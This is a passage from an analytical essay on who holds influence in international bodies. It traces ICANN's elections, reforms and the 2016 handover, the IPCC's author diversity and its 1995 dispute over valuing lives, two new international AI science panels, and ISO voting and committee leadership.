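In November 1999 the board favoured having users elect a council that would choose the directors. Campaigners protested, and at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000 the board agreed to direct elections, but for only five of the nine seats. Four of the founding appointees kept the other four.

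The supporting organisations had already filled their nine seats, with no rule about regions. ICANN's bylaws required the board to include people from five regions of the world, so the users' seats had to satisfy the whole requirement. Each region would therefore elect one director. The Carter Center's report notes that this decision ruled out proportional representation, and it uses the term "path-dependent". Because the business and technical groups chose first, only the users were restricted in their choice of directors.

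Anyone with an email address and a postal address could join ICANN's At-Large membership. ICANN expected 10,000 registrations, according to *ICANN Swamped With At-Large Registrations* (Afzali, 2000), while the Carter Center gives an informal estimate of 20,000. About 158,000 people registered. A late rush, much of it from Asia, overwhelmed the server for days, but ICANN refused to extend the deadline. It then mailed each applicant a code, using only the Latin alphabet, and many letters never arrived. About 76,000 people used their codes to activate their membership, and 34,035 voted in October 2000.

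| Region | Members able to vote | Votes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40.5% |
| Total | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% |

Each region elected one director, so a vote in Africa carried about 136 times the weight of one in Asia-Pacific. The election committee knew regional seats would have this kind of effect and assumed a later worldwide ballot for the remaining four seats would balance it, but ICANN never held that ballot.

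The voting system failed for half of the first day, and an error on the last day blocked 2,800 people, though 2,685 of them later managed to vote. According to HPCwire (2000), ICANN refused on privacy grounds to give them the names of registered voters, which kept candidates from campaigning effectively. The Carter Center doubted the integrity of the voters' list because one person could register several times with different email addresses. It also relayed a Japanese campaign group's report that a company and some government agencies in Japan had apparently solicited votes for a Japanese candidate.

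The Carter Center still judged the election acceptable as a first experiment. Its observer had sat on the committee that designed the election, as the report says, and so was partly evaluating that committee's work. But a separate group of researchers, the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, reached a similar view in *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001) and thought that more time and money could fix many of the technical faults.

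The election brought more scrutiny to ICANN, but there is little sign that it changed ICANN's policies. ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) called the North American winner, Karl Auerbach, "a fierce critic" of ICANN, and the European winner, Andy Mueller-Maguhn, came from a German hackers' club. Two critics could not carry a vote on a board of nineteen. The old board also chose the first seven new domain endings, including .info and .biz, at the November 2000 meeting, just before the elected directors took their seats. In 2002 Auerbach had to sue ICANN to inspect its corporate records, and he won.

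### The 2002 reform: a committee instead of voters

ICANN commissioned a study of what to do next. Its own study committee recommended keeping elected seats but reducing their number and letting only domain name holders vote. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study proposed that users elect nine directors, as many as the supporting organisations chose together.

In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that a purely private body could not do the job and that worldwide elections were unworkable. He proposed that governments nominate a third of the board. The new bylaws, which the board approved in October 2002, ended the elections but did not give governments those seats. They created fifteen voting seats. The supporting organisations chose six directors, a nominating committee chose eight, and the president held the last seat. Most of the nominating committee's members came from groups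 already inside ICANN.

Users got an advisory committee, with some members chosen by regional user associations and the rest by the nominating committee. The advisory committee could send a non-voting representative to board meetings. Users did not regain a voting seat on the board until 2010, and the associations and the advisory committee fill that seat without a general ballot.

The bylaws let the board abolish seats that users had filled, and the elected directors were too few to stop it. But this was more than founders taking back a concession, because the election had real problems, and fewer than a quarter of those who registered had voted. Palfrey, who supported structural reform, thought the experiment misdirected because ICANN's narrow technical job did not suit mass participation. Palfrey also found that thousands of users had sent comments or attended meetings with little apparent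 effect on important decisions, and blamed a structure so complicated that few people could work out how to contribute. On that view, another election would have brought in new people who still could not direct the organization.

But the reform did not settle the argument. Twelve years after the founding, Gunnarson (2010) wrote in *A Fresh Start for ICANN* that people still widely thought ICANN lacked accountability, transparency and legitimacy. By then the Commerce Department had let lapse a separate agreement that allowed it to check whether ICANN was keeping its commitments, but it kept its contract over the root zone.

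### Ending the American contract

Under that contract, ICANN sent each root zone change to the Commerce Department, which checked that ICANN had followed its own policies and then passed the change to Verisign, the company that maintains the file. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* says there is no record of the department ever refusing a change.

However, the department could influence decisions earlier in the process. In 2005, after the board had agreed to negotiate a contract for .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, a senior Commerce official wrote to ask for a delay, citing thousands of complaints. The board rejected the application in 2007. Other governments had also objected, so the letter was not the only cause of the rejection. The board approved .xxx in 2011, after an independent panel found against its earlier decision.

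Foreign governments had long resented the contract. By 2003, Brazil, India, South Africa, China and Saudi Arabia were pressing for the United Nations to have a larger role, and in 2005 the European Union proposed giving governments more control. The United States refused. The summit that year created the Internet Governance Forum, which discusses policy but cannot decide it. The timing suggests that Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 broke the stalemate, but the cause is uncertain. That October, the heads of ICANN and the main technical bodies jointly called for faster internationalisation of ICANN.

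On 14 March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role if the internet community produced an acceptable plan. One condition was that the plan could not put governments or an intergovernmental body in the department's place. The department thus used the last of its authority to protect its founding choice of a private body. Governments could not reopen that choice by a vote as long as the United States judged the plans.

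The work then ran in two streams. A coordination group of thirty people first met in July 2014 and asked three communities for proposals, one each for names, numerical addresses and technical codes. The groups for addresses and codes delivered theirs by January 2015. The names group took until June and made its plan depend on the second stream, which dealt with ICANN's accountability. The group's members worried that ICANN's board would answer to nobody without the American contract.

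The accountability group started in December 2014. In 2015 it proposed making the community a legal member of the company, a status that carries strong rights under Californian law. The board objected that this was risky and untested. The group settled for a weaker status, which gives the community the right to appoint and remove directors, plus powers listed in the bylaws. The department had already extended its contract by a year to give the groups time.

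ICANN sent the combined plan to Washington in March 2016, and the department accepted it in June. Republican senators tried to block the handover, and four American states asked a federal court to stop it. A judge refused on 30 September, and the contract expired at midnight. An affiliate of ICANN now runs the technical functions.

The new bylaws give five groups powers over the board: the address registries, the managers of country endings, the council for generic endings, the users' committee and the governments' committee. Together they can reject budgets and plans, veto changes to the most important bylaws, remove individual directors or dismiss the whole board. Dismissing the board needs the support of four groups, so any two can prevent it by withholding support. Governments find it hard to agree, so in practice the other four groups would probably all have to support it.

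The handover was completed two and a half years after it was announced and sixteen years after the deadline of 2000. ICANN put its cost at $32 million up to the end of 2016, of which $15 million went to lawyers, as Murphy (2017) reported in *ICANN's divorce from the US cost $32 million*. An earlier breakdown, reproduced by the blog Domain Mondo, covers the $23.3 million that ICANN spent from July 2014 to March 2016.

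| Item | Spending |
|---|---|
| Legal services | $10.8 million |
| Telecommunications and language services | $3.0 million |
| Other professional services | $2.5 million |
| Travel and meetings | $2.1 million |
| Lobbying the US government | $1.1 million |
| Remainder, mostly staff | $3.8 million |

The cost grew because the community insisted on independent lawyers rather than relying on ICANN's. In the first financial year, ICANN spent $8.7 million against a budget of $6.9 million, and attributed the largest overrun to $3.1 million of unbudgeted independent legal advice (ICANN, 2015). But that advice allowed the volunteers to negotiate with the board on roughly equal terms.

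These figures cover only direct costs, with no share of overheads, according to ICANN's *U.S. Government IANA Stewardship Transition Project Costs* (2015). They also exclude the value of participants' unpaid hours. Work continued after the contract ended, and ICANN budgeted about $3 million more for unfinished accountability projects in the year from July 2017.

### What governments gained

Governments have had a committee at ICANN from the beginning, but its role is to advise. Since 2002, when the board goes against the committee's advice, it has had to explain why and look for a solution both sides can accept. The 2016 bylaws added that if no government formally objected to the advice, the board needs a 60 percent vote to reject it. On a board of sixteen, that raises the votes needed from nine to ten.

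A single government can remove this protection from the committee's advice by objecting to it, and that condition matters more than the extra vote. Governments also gained a place among the five groups with powers over the board, but they lose their vote whenever the other groups challenge a board decision based on the committee's consensus advice. They still have no voting director.

The dispute over .amazon shows how much influence advice can have. The retailer Amazon applied for the ending, and Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region they share. In 2013, after the United States stopped resisting, the governments' committee advised against the application, and the board rejected it in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel, which ruled in 2017 that the board should not have relied on the advice without examining the reasons for it. After talks with the Amazon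 countries failed, ICANN let the company have the ending. The governments could not prevent this, but they delayed it for years, which is more than most users' groups have managed.

Most governments have more control over their own country's ending, the one that matters most to them, than over generic endings such as .com. National law applies to the managers of .cn or .fr, and ICANN's policies affect these endings much less. This may help explain why governments that complained about ICANN for two decades never built a rival root.

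### Did the decisions change?

ICANN's largest programme since its founding has been the sale of new domain endings. The round that opened in 2012 drew 1,930 applications, and CircleID (2016) calculated that they brought in about $357 million. Applicants from North America and Europe submitted 1,586 of them, or 82 percent, while applicants from Africa submitted 17. ICANN had had regional quotas for its board since 1999, but the $185,000 application fee did more than any of those quotas to determine who took part. For the 2026 round, ICANN set the fee at $227,000 and offered discounts of 75 to 85 percent to applicants that qualify for help. The discounts are a real change in policy, but they came fourteen years later, after the largest companies had already taken many of the most attractive names.

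The 2016 powers had little bearing on two later disputes over .org, the ending that many charities use. They cover budgets, plans, bylaws and directors, but give the community no right to reject a contract. In 2019 ICANN removed the limits on what .org's operator could charge, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments it had received opposed the change. Later that year the operator's owner agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for over a billion dollars. ICANN's board refused consent in April 2020, after protests and a letter from California's attorney general urging it to refuse. The attorney general was the official with the most obvious leverage, being responsible for supervising non-profit companies in California, where the founders had incorporated ICANN in 1998.

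### How people judge ICANN

The best evidence on ICANN's standing comes from interviews in 2018 and 2019. Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, asked 467 people inside ICANN and 62 others active in internet policy how much confidence they had in ICANN, on a scale from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Staff averaged 3.11, directors 3.00, participants in ICANN's policy work 2.45, and the outsiders 2.18.

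Confidence in ICANN fell with distance from its centre, but within the organisation it did not rise with power. Participants from governments, which have a secondary role, scored 2.58, slightly above the domain name industry at 2.45. Participants from Sub-Saharan Africa scored 2.72 and those from Europe 2.42. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending since 2012 to support participants from under-represented regions may explain this difference. In a parallel survey of 860 people, leaders outside internet policy gave ICANN 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, which placed it fifth among fourteen international institutions. However, half of these leaders had no opinion. The average was below 1.3 in South Africa and the Philippines.

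In *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (2022), Jongen and Scholte asked the 467 insiders about who had influence. Almost half saw the largest possible gap in influence between people with advanced English and those without it, and 40 percent said the same of rich and poor regions. Many found this troubling. But apart from the regional gap, such views had almost no connection with their confidence in ICANN. They gave more weight to things like accountability and whether ICANN solved problems.

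The sample did not include people who had given up on ICANN or could never afford to attend, so the scores measure the satisfaction of those who stayed. About a quarter of those interviewed were white men over forty from rich regions with advanced English, while only five people were on the disadvantaged side of all five divisions the study examined. Jongen and Scholte conclude that insiders are unlikely to insist on greater equality, even when they favour it in principle. A founding pattern can therefore last without anyone using a veto to defend it.

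### The case for keeping governments at a distance

Defenders of the founding design reply that the focus on representation overlooks the main result, that the system works. The internet grew from a network for specialists to one with billions of users, and a name still leads to the same place almost everywhere. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study, which called for far more public representation, also concluded that the role of governments should stay limited, because the internet changes quickly and treaty bodies lack the speed and expertise to keep up. The defenders' appeal to results, or output legitimacy, is stronger for ICANN than it would be for most bodies because anyone can check whether names work.

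ICANN's insiders largely share this view. They gave an average rating of 3.14 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a technical body with no formal role for states, and 1.50 to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members are governments. But people who prefer intergovernmental bodies are less likely to spend their careers at ICANN. The outsiders, whom the researchers recruited from regulars at the UN's forum, also rated the task force higher, but by a smaller margin.

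The US government oversaw the root zone until 2016, so the earlier record provides little evidence of how it would run without government oversight. The ten years since provide better evidence. The root zone has kept running with no state in charge, and authoritarian governments have not taken over as some American senators predicted. Whether a treaty body would have done worse is unknown. Governments already supervise many country endings without breaking the network, which suggests that the technical danger of government control was smaller than its opponents believed. The stronger worry was that governments would use control over names to restrict speech, and the .xxx case shows that this applied to Washington as well.

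Governments have recently shown little interest in starting over. A United Nations review that ended in December 2025 made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and left ICANN's role unchanged. The sharper recent dispute over participation was in Africa, where AFRINIC, the registry that distributes the region's internet addresses, had no working board from 2022 until September 2025. Its court-appointed receiver annulled an election in June 2025 after complaints about proxy votes. AFRINIC and the four other regional registries together form one of the groups with powers over ICANN's board.

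## The IPCC: open to every government, written mostly by scientists from rich ones

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses what scientists know about climate change and reports to governments every five to seven years. Unlike the Basel Committee and ICANN, it has been open to every government from the start, and 195 states now belong. It can therefore help show whether rich countries dominate international bodies only because few countries founded those bodies.

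Any member country of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) can join the IPCC and have a say in what its reports cover and how their summaries are worded. Leadership posts and places on the author teams are scarcer, and almost every later correction has concerned them.

### Why governments got control

In 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that the world would probably warm more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes how Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), then wanted a climate treaty like the one he had just negotiated on ozone. In 1986, UNEP, the WMO and a council of scientific unions set up an advisory group of six experts, two from each sponsor. One of the six, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later said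 the group had "no money and no muscle". But workshops held under its name soon proposed limits on the rate of warming.

The United States had the most climate expertise and the largest emissions of any country, and it was the UN's biggest funder. Its agencies disagreed. The Environmental Protection Agency had warned of possible catastrophe, while the National Research Council had advised waiting in its assessment. As a compromise, the agencies proposed that governments run the scientific assessment themselves. The WMO took up the idea in 1987, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988. The advisory group met for the last time in 1990.

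The United States, the strongest founder, asked for the widest membership. This probably suited it, because scientists acting independently had begun to recommend policy, and a body of governments would move more carefully. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*, governments agree the scope of each assessment, elect its scientific leaders and nominate authors. They also approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, but accept the long underlying chapters without rewriting them.

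The first leaders came largely from the big powers. Bolin chaired the panel, and Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States each supplied the chairman of one of its three working groups.

### The committee, the travel money and the paired chairs

Few developing countries attended the IPCC's first session. By February 1989 the panel had a subgroup working on the problem, and in June, seven months after that session, it created a Special Committee on the Participation of Developing Countries, chaired by France, with Algeria, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya among its members. By comparison, Hong Kong and Singapore waited 18 years for the Basel Committee to respond to their complaints by giving them seats.

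The committee's 1990 summary, which the IPCC (2018) put on its website, lists five obstacles: too little information, poor communication, few trained people, weak coordination between ministries and a shortage of money. It also records a disagreement about priorities. Developing countries had about three quarters of the world's people but produced about a quarter of its greenhouse gases. Many of their governments preferred to spend on poverty, and they doubted that rich countries would pay for cleaner technology. Some absences were therefore deliberate, and paying for travel would not have prevented them.

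The committee still asked for uninterrupted funding for plane tickets. It also wanted rich countries to pay for more than one expert from each country, since a lone delegate cannot follow several meetings at once. The panel let the committee lapse after the first assessment, but travel support continued through a trust fund that depends on voluntary contributions from governments. The fund helps experts from developing countries and from the formerly communist "economies in transition". Authors get no pay for their work. At the panel's 2025 session in Peru, the chair was still urging governments to make their contributions predictable, according to the draft minutes (IPCC, 2026).

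The leadership changed more thoroughly. From the second assessment, each working group had two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel also divides the seats on its bureau, its elected leadership, among the WMO's six regions. Rajendra Pachauri of India became the first chair from a developing country, as Langenberg reported at the time, and Hoesung Lee of South Korea followed him. The bureau has 34 members, so most countries have never had a seat. Nepal got its first in 2023, according to Dialogue Earth's *IPCC vice-chair vows to give Himalayas attention they deserve* (2023).

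Co-chairs matter because they pick the authors, but they rely on a technical support unit, a small staff that runs the working group day to day. The co-chair posts were balanced between rich and poorer countries, but the staff were based in the rich partner's country. The minutes of a bureau meeting, published by the IPCC (2010), list the heads of the three units in Switzerland, the United States and Germany. Their groups' other co-chairs came from China, Argentina, Cuba and Mali.

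### Counting the authors

Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists for author teams, and the co-chairs and the bureau choose from the nominees. Standring's *Participant Diversity* describes the rule that a team should include at least one expert from a developing country, and normally two or more. This is a low bar, since many chapters in the fifth assessment had about fifteen authors, and two would be about 13 percent of a team that size.

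How much IPCC authorship has changed depends on who is counted. For the second, third and fourth assessments, the IPCC (2009) counted lead authors and coordinating lead authors by the country where they worked, and excluded economies in transition from the developing-country share. For the fifth, the IPCC also counted review editors, who check that authors deal with comments, and included economies in transition in that share. The IPCC (2025) used the same wider groups for the sixth and seventh. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, and Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted by workplace throughout. The "global south" in both articles includes all of Asia except Japan.

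| Assessment | Share | Authors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 11% | about 100 | Tandon |
| Second (1995) | 20.5% | 473 | IPCC |
| Third (2001) | 30.1% | 544 | IPCC |
| Fourth (2007) | 29.7% | 475 | IPCC |
| Fifth (2013–14) | 36% | 836 | IPCC |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 44% | 721 | IPCC |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 38% | over 700 | Tandon |
| Seventh (due 2028–29) | 51% | 664 | IPCC |
| Seventh (due 2028–29) | 42% | over 660 | Tandon |

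The IPCC announced that more than half of the authors for its seventh assessment were from developing countries and economies in transition. Counted by where they work, the share is 42 percent. Much of the difference comes from scientists who moved abroad. Of the 59 authors working in Britain, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Both counts are valid. A Kenyan in London may know a good deal about Kenya, but British institutions gain the experience and prestige of IPCC work.

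Part of the rise also reflects fewer Americans, which increases other regions' percentages even if the number of African authors, for example, stays the same. Americans made up almost 30 percent of the first report's authors, but about 10 percent for the sixth assessment (74 of 721) and 8 percent for the seventh (55 of 664). In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials away from a planning meeting in China, and in January 2026 it announced that the United States, a founder of the IPCC, would leave it.

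The poorest countries have gained least. Standring found that low and lower-middle income countries supplied only 14 percent of the sixth assessment's authors. *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) counted authors by country across the first four assessments. Europe and North America accounted for 73 percent of participation, and 45 percent of countries had never had an author. National income, population, use of English and higher education all helped to predict which countries took part. The IPCC's record therefore suggests that unequal research capacity can produce a lopsided body even when its founding was open to all.

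### Where the candidates drop out

In 2009 the panel told its vice-chairs to find out what was going wrong, and the secretariat sent governments a questionnaire. Governments had nine days to reply and only 38 did, so the answers are a rough guide. Seven of the 14 developing and transition countries that answered the question had nominated nobody for the fourth assessment, compared with one of 11 developed countries. None of the 20 countries that rated their own representation among the authors chose "well represented".

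The other weak point was how the IPCC selected experts. A respondent from the Central African Republic wrote that seven experts had been nominated for the fourth assessment and related work and that the IPCC had chosen none. A Chinese respondent linked the limited place of Chinese findings in the reports to the small number of Chinese lead authors and the few citations of work not in English. Two vice-chairs, Lee and van Ypersele (2009), took recommendations to the panel that October in *Improving Participation of Developing/EIT Countries in the IPCC*.

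On 19 May 2010 the bureau's members complained that the proposed author list for the fifth assessment had too few women and too few experts from developing countries. The working groups came back with a new list the next afternoon, and the members found it "much more balanced". Experts from developing countries still made up 36 percent of the final list, and only 24 percent of the group on physical science. A committee can revise its selection overnight, but it can choose only from the people governments have nominated.

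Joining an author team does not guarantee full participation either. In a 2019 IPCC survey on gender, only 65 percent of the 533 respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Authors told Tandon that meetings run in English, that the people who speak up most come from cultures that expect it, and that many universities in poor countries cannot afford the journals authors are supposed to assess. *Adverse Climate*, an essay by contributors to the sixth assessment, collects similar experiences. *Government Participation in Virtual Negotiations* (Bayer, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) found that more countries attended when governments approved that assessment's reports by video during the pandemic, but that larger delegations were not necessarily more active.

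These corrections have had little visible effect on the budget. The main drawback has been delay, since it took from 1989 to 2025 for citizens of developing countries to fill about half the places. The IPCC has an advantage over Basel because a new team writes each assessment afresh, so early choices do not bind later authors, whereas Basel's capital rules bind a new member's banks. The IPCC has also lost little ground to rivals. One contributor told Standring that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on climate change, but "It would have a fraction of the impact that an IPCC report does". The IPCC has this input legitimacy partly because every government signs off the summary.

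### The price of a life in 1995

In the second assessment, authors and governments disagreed over a chapter in the volume on economics. The chapter, written by a team under the British economist David Pearce, estimated in dollars the damage that climate change would do, which meant putting a dollar value on deaths.

Economists estimate the value of a life from what people will pay for a little more safety. If each of 100,000 people would pay $15 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, the group would pay $1.5 million and could expect to save one life. Economists call that amount the value of a "statistical life". People with a tenth of the income can pay only about a tenth as much, so the same method values their lives at about $150,000. The estimates behind the chapter were about $1.5 million for a life in rich countries and $100,000 to $150,000 for a life in the poorest.

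The values assigned to lives can greatly change the estimated cost of warming. Suppose warming kills 10,000 people in rich countries and 100,000 in poor ones. If a life is valued at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones, each group's deaths add $15 billion, for a total of $30 billion. If every life is valued at $1.5 million, the total is $165 billion. The lower total makes cutting emissions look less worthwhile, and most of the people who would die are in the group whose lives are valued less.

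The Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, attacked the figures. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments before the Berlin climate conference in the spring of 1995 and rejected the idea that a poor person's life should be worth less. Pearce's side made a serious argument in reply, that the figures describe what people themselves would give up for safety, and that a poor country using the rich-country value in its own planning might spend money on reducing small risks when its citizens would rather spend it on food or clean water.

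That defence works best when the people who bear the risk also pay to reduce it. But much of the harm from climate change falls on people who did little to cause it. What a poor family could pay to avoid a danger is then a strange measure of what others owe for creating it. The family might demand far more money to accept the danger.

Governments could not agree on the passage in Geneva in July 1995 and settled it in Montreal in October. The summary they approved said there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. It also said that the research came mainly from developed countries, and that almost all of it had given lives in developing countries a lower value. It put the overall damage at "a few per cent" of world output, where the chapter had given 1.5 to 2 percent. Pearce objected to the summary and refused to rework the chapter, which kept its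 figures.

Two of the seven lead authors, including Pachauri, the future chair, worked at an institute in New Delhi, a higher proportion than in the assessment as a whole. The figures stayed in despite their presence because the team's job was to assess published research, and rich countries had produced nearly all of it. Authors with different training might still have led with the number of deaths rather than their monetary value. But governments raised the objection that changed the summary politicians read, though not the chapter itself. Developing countries could press that objection because they were members and the summary needed their consent.

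### Different passports, similar training

Adding authors from poor countries may bring in fewer new ideas than the percentages suggest. The fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions had the best geographic balance of the three, with 46 percent of its team from developing countries and economies in transition. But in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), Esteve Corbera and colleagues traced where the team had studied and worked, and found that American and British institutions dominated their training. They also found that a small number of the team regularly wrote papers together, and that economists, engineers and natural scientists far outnumbered scholars from the humanities.

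Hannah Hughes and Matthew Paterson studied the same volume in *Narrowing the Climate Field* (2017). They argue that a limited set of institutions and disciplines gained the authority to define what counts as mitigation, and so narrowed the range of policies that readers would take seriously.

Neither study shows that the text would have read differently with other authors. A degree from an American university does not fix anyone's opinions, and frequent co-authorship may only mean that a field is small. Showing an effect on content requires connecting particular authors with particular passages. Crippa and Bayer (2026) come closer to this in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*. They argue that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias a report, and they offer evidence from governments' comments on the draft summary of the sixth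 assessment's volume on mitigation. If they are right, countries with no authors lose influence over the wording too, even though they have the same formal say in approving it.

The gaps in what the reports cover are easier to see. According to PreventionWeb's *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*, the people who wrote one report on the impacts of warming said it gave too little insight into threats in poorer places. They relied on published studies, most of them by scientists in rich countries. A wider author team can find more of the existing research, including work in other languages, but it has no budget to commission the missing studies.

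### Two panels for AI

Two bodies now try to play a role for AI similar to the IPCC's for climate. The older one began at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments backed a scientific report on advanced AI. The British government asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it and supplied the secretariat. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, and a second followed in February 2026.

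Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel that commented on the first report. The countries included China, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Bengio and the writers, most of whom worked in North America or Europe, made the final decisions on the content. The design thus repeats the IPCC's early pattern of involving many governments while drawing authors from a narrower group, but it leaves out the line-by-line approval that let governments rewrite the 1995 summary.

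The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and speak for themselves rather than for their governments. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

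The AI panel's founders set rules for balance from the start. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, an arrangement IPCC working groups have had only since their second assessment. No nationality can therefore hold more than 5 percent of the panel's 40 seats, whereas Americans made up almost 30 percent of the first IPCC report's authors. But the IPCC's figures make clear a gap in the limit, because ten members of ten different nationalities could all work at American universities. The panel also has to summarise existing research, and a few companies in the United States and China hold much of the evidence about the most capable models. The founding resolution excludes military uses from the panel's remit, so its threat model leaves them out whoever the members are.

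AI risk researchers have been wary of copying the IPCC too closely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who liked the idea of a single body that compares many independent risk models. But participants thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the models. They expected AI companies and their home governments to apply similar pressure. They also thought wide participation makes a body more legitimate but gives more parties a chance to hold out for softer wording.

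This pressure does not always favour the low number. In the 1995 dispute, poor countries used the consensus rule to cast doubt on an estimate they thought too low. A smaller body of experts could have published that estimate without them. The UN's AI panel does not need governments to approve its text, which removes the pressure that the workshop feared. But because no government has endorsed the findings, a government that dislikes them can more easily ignore them.

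## ISO: one vote per country, but unequal attendance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary technical standards on subjects from freight container dimensions to information security management. Any country can join through its national standards body, and every full member has one vote. Delegates from 25 countries, including Brazil, Chile, China, India and Mexico, agreed to found ISO in London in 1946. Germany joined in 1951 and Japan in 1952. Yet at the end of 2023, according to ISO (2024), Germany ran more of its committees than any other country and Japan came joint fourth, while Chile and Mexico ran none. Founding ISO seems to have brought little lasting advantage, and arriving early and well prepared in each of its several hundred committees matters more.

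ISO's standards, like Basel's, affect countries that had little part in writing them. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) estimates that ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical products, account for about 80 percent of all international product standards. World Trade Organization rules oblige member states to use such standards, whenever possible, as the technical basis of laws that affect imports. A voluntary standard can therefore become a legal requirement in a country that sent nobody to the meetings.

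### How a draft becomes a standard

Each country has one national body in ISO, which may be a government agency or, as in the United States, a private association. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* counts 130 full members, plus 43 in two cheaper categories with fewer rights. Full members choose how involved to be in each committee. Participating members must vote and take an active part, while observing members may comment but need not vote. One national body provides the secretariat for each committee, and smaller working groups of experts write the drafts.

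A new project needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and four or five of them must each name an expert to work on it. The working group then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until the members reach consensus. Every ISO member then has 12 weeks to vote on the draft, according to ISO's guide for delegates (2020). Committee leaders can add a final two-month yes-or-no vote. ISO's page about voting gives the same rule for both votes: two-thirds of the participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

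Suppose a committee has 30 participating members. If nobody else votes, eight of them can block a draft, because eight is more than a quarter of 30. If 20 countries outside the committee also vote, and all approve, the draft can pass despite ten objections from participating members. Outside countries can also block a draft that all 30 participating members support. Eleven negative votes would be enough, since 11 of 41 is 27 percent.

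This gives formal power to countries that never attended a meeting. But they need an expert who can write the technical reasons, and they can only accept or reject a text that other people wrote. By then the working group has chosen which national standard to start from, what to measure and where to set the limits.

### Who attends and who leads

In 2025 the World Bank and ISO surveyed national standards bodies, and 116 replied. The median body in a low-income country took part in three ISO or IEC committees and sent one delegate to ISO's committee meetings in 2024. In high-income countries the figures were 70 committees and 58 delegates. Only 13 of the 24 low-income members replied, and those that didn't are probably less active, so the real gap may be wider.

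Smaller budgets explain part of this. The median annual budget of a national standards body was about $2 million in low-income countries and $13 million in high-income ones, according to the World Bank's *National Standards Bodies* (2025). Age matters too. The average body in a low-income country is 31 years old, half the age of its high-income counterpart, so many ISO committees are older than the national bodies that now want to join them. The gap is widest in information technology, the field that includes ISO's committee on AI. Low-income countries make up 1.4 percent of committee members there, compared with 13 percent in food and agriculture.

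The secretariat is the most coveted post, although it is supposed to be neutral. Its staff prepare the meetings, circulate drafts, track comments and report on progress. A national body keeps the job until it gives it up or ISO's management board reassigns it. ISO published the 2012 figures below, and the later ones come from its report for 2023.

| Country | Secretariats, 2012 | Secretariats, 2023 |
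|---|---|---|
| Germany | 131 | 133 |
| United States | 119 | 93 |
| France | 67 | 82 |
| China | 51 | 81 |
| United Kingdom | 66 | 75 |
| India | 8 | 11 |
| South Africa | 10 | 11 |
| Brazil | 8 | 3 |

The six largest holders, including Japan with 81, had 71 percent of all secretariats in 2023. African countries had 14, of which South Africa held 11. In 2010, 38 of 107 full members ran at least one secretariat, according to ISO (2011). By 2023 there were 127 full members, each with a full vote, but only 37 ran a secretariat.

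China's rise shows that newcomers can gain a large role in ISO if they have the means. China had six secretariats in 2000, according to *Participation in ISO*, a report on Chinese standardisation by the European project SESEC. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) finds that China is now the most active participant across ISO and the IEC. China was a founder in 1946, but its membership lapsed and it rejoined only in 1978. Founding status therefore cannot account for the growth, which favours the explanation based on power. Germany's steady total fits path dependence better, though Germany also remains a large exporter with plenty of engineers to send.

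### Why some rich countries do better than others

American firms are less comfortable in ISO than European ones, and wealth does not explain the difference. Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in five countries in 2001 and 2002. They found that 87 percent of American firms and 95 percent of European firms agreed that standard-setting would keep moving to the international level. The great majority of European firms also said it should happen there first and foremost, but American firms were almost evenly split.

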